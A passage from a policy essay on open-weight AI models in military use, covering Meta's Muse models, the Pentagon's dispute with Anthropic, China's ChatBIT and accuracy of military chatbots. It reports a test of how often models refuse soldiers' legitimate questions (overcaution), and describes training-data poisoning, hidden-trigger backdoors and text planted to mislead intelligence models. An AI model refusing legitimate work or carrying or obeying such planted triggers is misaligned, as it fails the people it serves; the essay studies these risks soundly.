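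Meta was less forthcoming about its larger models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September Meta wouldn't say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. On October 15 it released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model to date. Chen (2026) treated this as a qualified change of direction in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The qualification is fair, because Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

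Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model in the cost example, so it needs about twice the memory. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. That setup could work for a small team, but an agency with thousands of people sending requests at once would need far more hardware.

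Muse Spark Open has its own license, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Meta's announcement doesn't mention military use or the exception Meta made for Llama. GSA and Kaplan also referred only to Llama in September 2025, so a defense agency would have to ask Meta or read the new license before assuming that the exception covers Muse Spark Open.

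The original offer still stands for agencies that want Llama, but by December 2026 Llama 4 was 20 months old and Meta had put its newer work into Muse. An agency that fine-tuned Llama on its own records can keep using that model indefinitely. If it wants a newer model from Meta, it can reuse the records, but it will have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing and get its security officials to approve the new system.

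## The dispute over open models in defense

People who favor open models in defense argue mainly that they give governments more control. A government that holds a model's weights gets the privacy and fine-tuning that Kaplan advertised for Llama, and it can keep using the model whatever the developer later decides. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 provides a real case to check this argument against, because the Pentagon was using Anthropic's closed model on classified networks.

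### The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on February 26 Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

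President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record behind them "slim".

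The Pentagon said it worried that Anthropic could interfere with software the military depended on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the supporting memo, cited the company's ability to change Claude's weights and guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange. It also told the appeals court that once the Defense Department deploys Claude, the company can't access it or switch it off (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

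The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts split. On August 27 the California court set aside one designation. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not persuade the majority either, because the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against deliberate sabotage, not against a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

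On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

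Open weights would have spared the Pentagon part of this trouble. If it had held its own copy of Claude under a license like Llama's, no one at Anthropic could have altered that copy, and the Pentagon would have had less reason to fear losing it in the middle of an operation. But the majority's point about amber applies to open models too. A downloaded Llama stays the same until someone retrains it, and an agency that wants a better model depends on a developer to release one. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's refusal.

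The Pentagon had just been through the kind of dispute that open-model advocates warn about, but it chose to spread its risk among several closed suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September 10. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and the replacements he praised were ChatGPT and Grok, both closed models.

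That choice also weakens the argument about secret data. In 2024, the ability to run Llama on a classified network looked like a clear advantage over closed models. By 2026, closed vendors were installing their models on such networks, and the government could keep its data there as well. It still has to negotiate with the vendor. Thayer (2026) objects to this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered in court that the government needn't buy a product that doesn't suit it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

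### Misuse and "minimal refusal rates"

The developer of an open model gives up the chance to notice misuse. An Anthropic executive could ask about the Maduro raid because Anthropic did business with the contractor. When someone downloads Llama, Meta has no customer to contact and no usage records to check.

Developers' one other safeguard is training a model to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon has wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a contract document describing OpenAI models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". The outlet obtained the document through a public records lawsuit for final contracts only. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then took that back.

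OpenAI says the phrase came from a draft and that the company rejected it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for this wording, but without the final text it does little to establish whether OpenAI agreed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that such wording probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

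If OpenAI's account is right, a closed developer was able to refuse the Pentagon. With an open model, the Pentagon wouldn't have had to ask, because it could retrain the model itself or hire a contractor to do it. Open models therefore remove a real check on the military, though the size of that loss is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI says it secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans, but The Intercept concluded that the company's February 2026 agreement still allows any use the government considers legal. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon's business.

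### ChatBIT and the Chinese models

The best-known military use of Llama without Meta's permission came from China. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were part of the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described a tool called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. Pomfret and Pang (2024), who first reported this for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, call the model Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama, so it isn't certain which generation the researchers used.

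Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's training data "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. The model has already learned language and general knowledge, in this case through training that Meta paid for. But Pineau was right to doubt that ChatBIT could do much. Its makers reported that it beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service.

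Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper in which two researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics, and another on using Llama in policing. Together the papers show that Meta's ban didn't stop Chinese researchers with military ties from building on its work, but not that China's military gained anything important from it. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS at a Singapore university, criticized international forums on AI for paying little attention to military uses of open models.

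By late 2026 a Chinese laboratory had much less reason to start from Llama. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index of tests. On December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different measure, puts the best open models an average of four months behind since January 2026.

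Withholding the weights of an American model denies China's military a capability only if the model is better than those China already has. On these figures, no American open model is better, at least in general ability, and Llama 4 is far older than Ergo. Withholding still matters for the most advanced closed models, because it preserves a lead of three or four months over anyone relying on downloadable models. Private models may extend that lead. An older or weaker model might also be unusually good at one dangerous task, which a general index wouldn't reveal.

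Developers can act on that last problem before release. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). After release, Moonshot can no longer reduce that ability, and users can try to train it back in.

The Trump administration wants more American open models to counter Chinese competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values", on the grounds that such models could become global standards in business and research. It also noted that many governments hold sensitive data they can't send to a vendor of closed models. The plan left each developer free to decide whether to release its weights, but said the federal government should create a supportive environment for those that do. Kaplan endorsed the plan on Meta's behalf.

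China's lead makes this argument more urgent. A foreign ministry or army that wants to run its own model will probably take the best one it can get, which in December 2026 is Chinese. If American companies stopped releasing weights, these institutions would have fewer alternatives and the Chinese military would lose nothing. However, the argument depends on American models being good, and Llama 4 is no longer good enough.

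### How reliable military chatbots are

Scale AI's Defense Llama, launched in November 2024, was the first prominent attempt to turn Llama into a military product. Scale fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy, and offered the result to US national security agencies through its own platform.

That same month The Intercept showed weapons experts an example from Scale's advertising in which a user asked the chatbot which bombs to use against a reinforced concrete building while limiting damage to the surroundings. The experts considered the answer too generic to be useful, and one called it worthless. Choosing a weapon depends on how the building is made, what is inside and who is nearby, and the user gave almost none of this information. Scale replied that the exchange was a hypothetical example for a website and didn't represent what a model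 trained and deployed for a particular customer would produce.

Scale's reply is plausible, but a company usually advertises its product with an answer it thinks is good. The episode is better evidence about Scale's judgment in 2024 than about what language models can do in 2026. Scale could have settled the question by publishing test results for the deployed model.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, narrower test, for which US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a soldier might ask and a cautious model might refuse. The test covered 31 public models and three military ones. Llama 4 Scout answered 54% of the questions, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick answered 44%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, answered the most among the public models, at 67%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4%.

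Openness made little difference to how a model behaved as released. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused 97% of the questions, while Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered more of them than Maverick did. Military training did not guarantee answers either. One military model the team built on a smaller gpt-oss model also refused 97%, and another, built on a French open model, answered 64%.

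These figures exaggerate how often a soldier would meet a refusal, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke one. They also don't measure accuracy, because the scoring counted any response with no sign of a refusal as an answer, even if it was wrong. The team has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much, since it works for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and is one of the partners Kaplan named.

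FitzGerald and colleagues want a military model that never refuses a legitimate question, since a soldier may need to understand a terrorist tactic to survive it. That is reasonable for a question about recognizing a bomb. For advice on an airstrike, the accuracy of the answer matters much more, and there is little public evidence about it. The team keeps its tests of military knowledge private for security reasons, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

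### Personal data and hidden attacks

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) doubt in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces should build on commercial models, open or closed. They focus on intelligence, surveillance and target selection, which they think policymakers have neglected while worrying about AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons.

Part of Khlaaf and colleagues' argument is that an adversary could use a commercial model to draw conclusions about people in its training data, or extract some of that data with the right prompts. Companies train large models on text and images from the web, including details about where people live, what they do and whom they know, which can help someone find them. Attackers have extracted training data without access to the weights, which is why the researchers also reject the idea that keeping weights secret protects national security.

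The rest concerns attacks on the military's own systems. Attackers can plant false or malicious material on websites that developers later use as training data. A model can also carry a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Safety-critical engineering normally guards against such tampering through traceability, a record of where every component came from and who worked on it. Commercial developers can't supply that record for billions of web pages and thousands of data workers. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military systems and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

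Their examples of civilian harm give their argument limited support. They cite Lavender and two other Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, but acknowledge that none is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind they are writing about. The systems show what can happen when an army acts on error-prone predictions about individuals, but not how often a language model would make such errors.

A defender of open models could reply that a classified network keeps out most attackers, who then can't question the military's copy to extract secrets it learned in fine-tuning. The agency can also test its own copy by attacking it for months before relying on it, which a closed vendor might not permit. Much of the work Meta advertises, such as condensing repair manuals, involves no targets and little personal data.

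This reply is good on extraction and logistics but less convincing on targeting. Poisoned training data is already in the model when the agency downloads it, so a network barrier can't remove it. Intelligence systems also have to read outside material, where an enemy can plant text meant to mislead the model. Open weights make that easier in one respect, because the enemy can download the same base model and practice the attack in private before trying it on the military's version. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research suggesting that such attacks often carry over from one version to the other.

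An army could avoid the problem of provenance by training its own model from scratch on data it had checked. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend studying this approach but admit that it wouldn't fix inaccuracy. Training such a model would also be very expensive, and the model would probably be worse, because much of a language model's ability comes from enormous quantities of unchecked text.

### What "open source" leaves out

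The dispute over whether Llama is "open source" bears on what an agency can find out about the model. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software such as Linux and rebuild the program from it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. To rebuild Llama, or to search its sources for planted material, an agency would need the training data, which Meta has not released.

Agencies can still run a downloaded model on their own test questions, look for hidden triggers, compare versions and examine its internal activity. They can also confirm that the copy in use is the one they tested, which is difficult when a model runs on a company's servers. But testing can only reveal faults that the testers think to look for.

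GZERO Media noted that critics also object to Meta's usage rules because an open-source license can't exclude a field of work such as defense. Meta's waiver for selected governments doesn't resolve this objection, since permission still depends on who the user is.

The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) avoids the dispute by calling a model "fully open" if it has a recognized open-source license and "open weight" if it doesn't. By that standard, Muse Glimmer is fully open and Llama is open weight. The distinction is useful to lawyers, but an open-source license doesn't help an agency worried about poisoned data.

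### Who is responsible

Meta has said since 2024 that the countries deploying its models are responsible for using them lawfully. In 2025 Kaplan cited a political declaration on responsible military AI that the US and many allies have joined. Meta's position is mostly right legally, because the laws of war bind states and their armed forces, and a commander can't pass the blame for an unlawful strike to the company whose software recommended it.

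Khlaaf partly agrees, telling The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions in war "that are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about a model's guardrails. That criticism applies more to Anthropic's limits than to Meta's hands-off approach. But leaving these decisions to governments means the public has to rely on them to police themselves, and they disclose very little. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, finds that even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work is hard to get.

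Another report by The Intercept (2026) showed that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers had them forecast the risks of their own future products. The developers know those products best, but they also want to sell them.

Meta can fairly let governments decide when to use force, but it is harder to defend leaving them all responsibility for the model, since Meta chose the training data and keeps it secret. If a tool built on Llama contributed to an unlawful strike, investigators would need the military's records to learn what the tool had recommended and who approved it. Meta would have no such records, and it could decline to disclose the training data.
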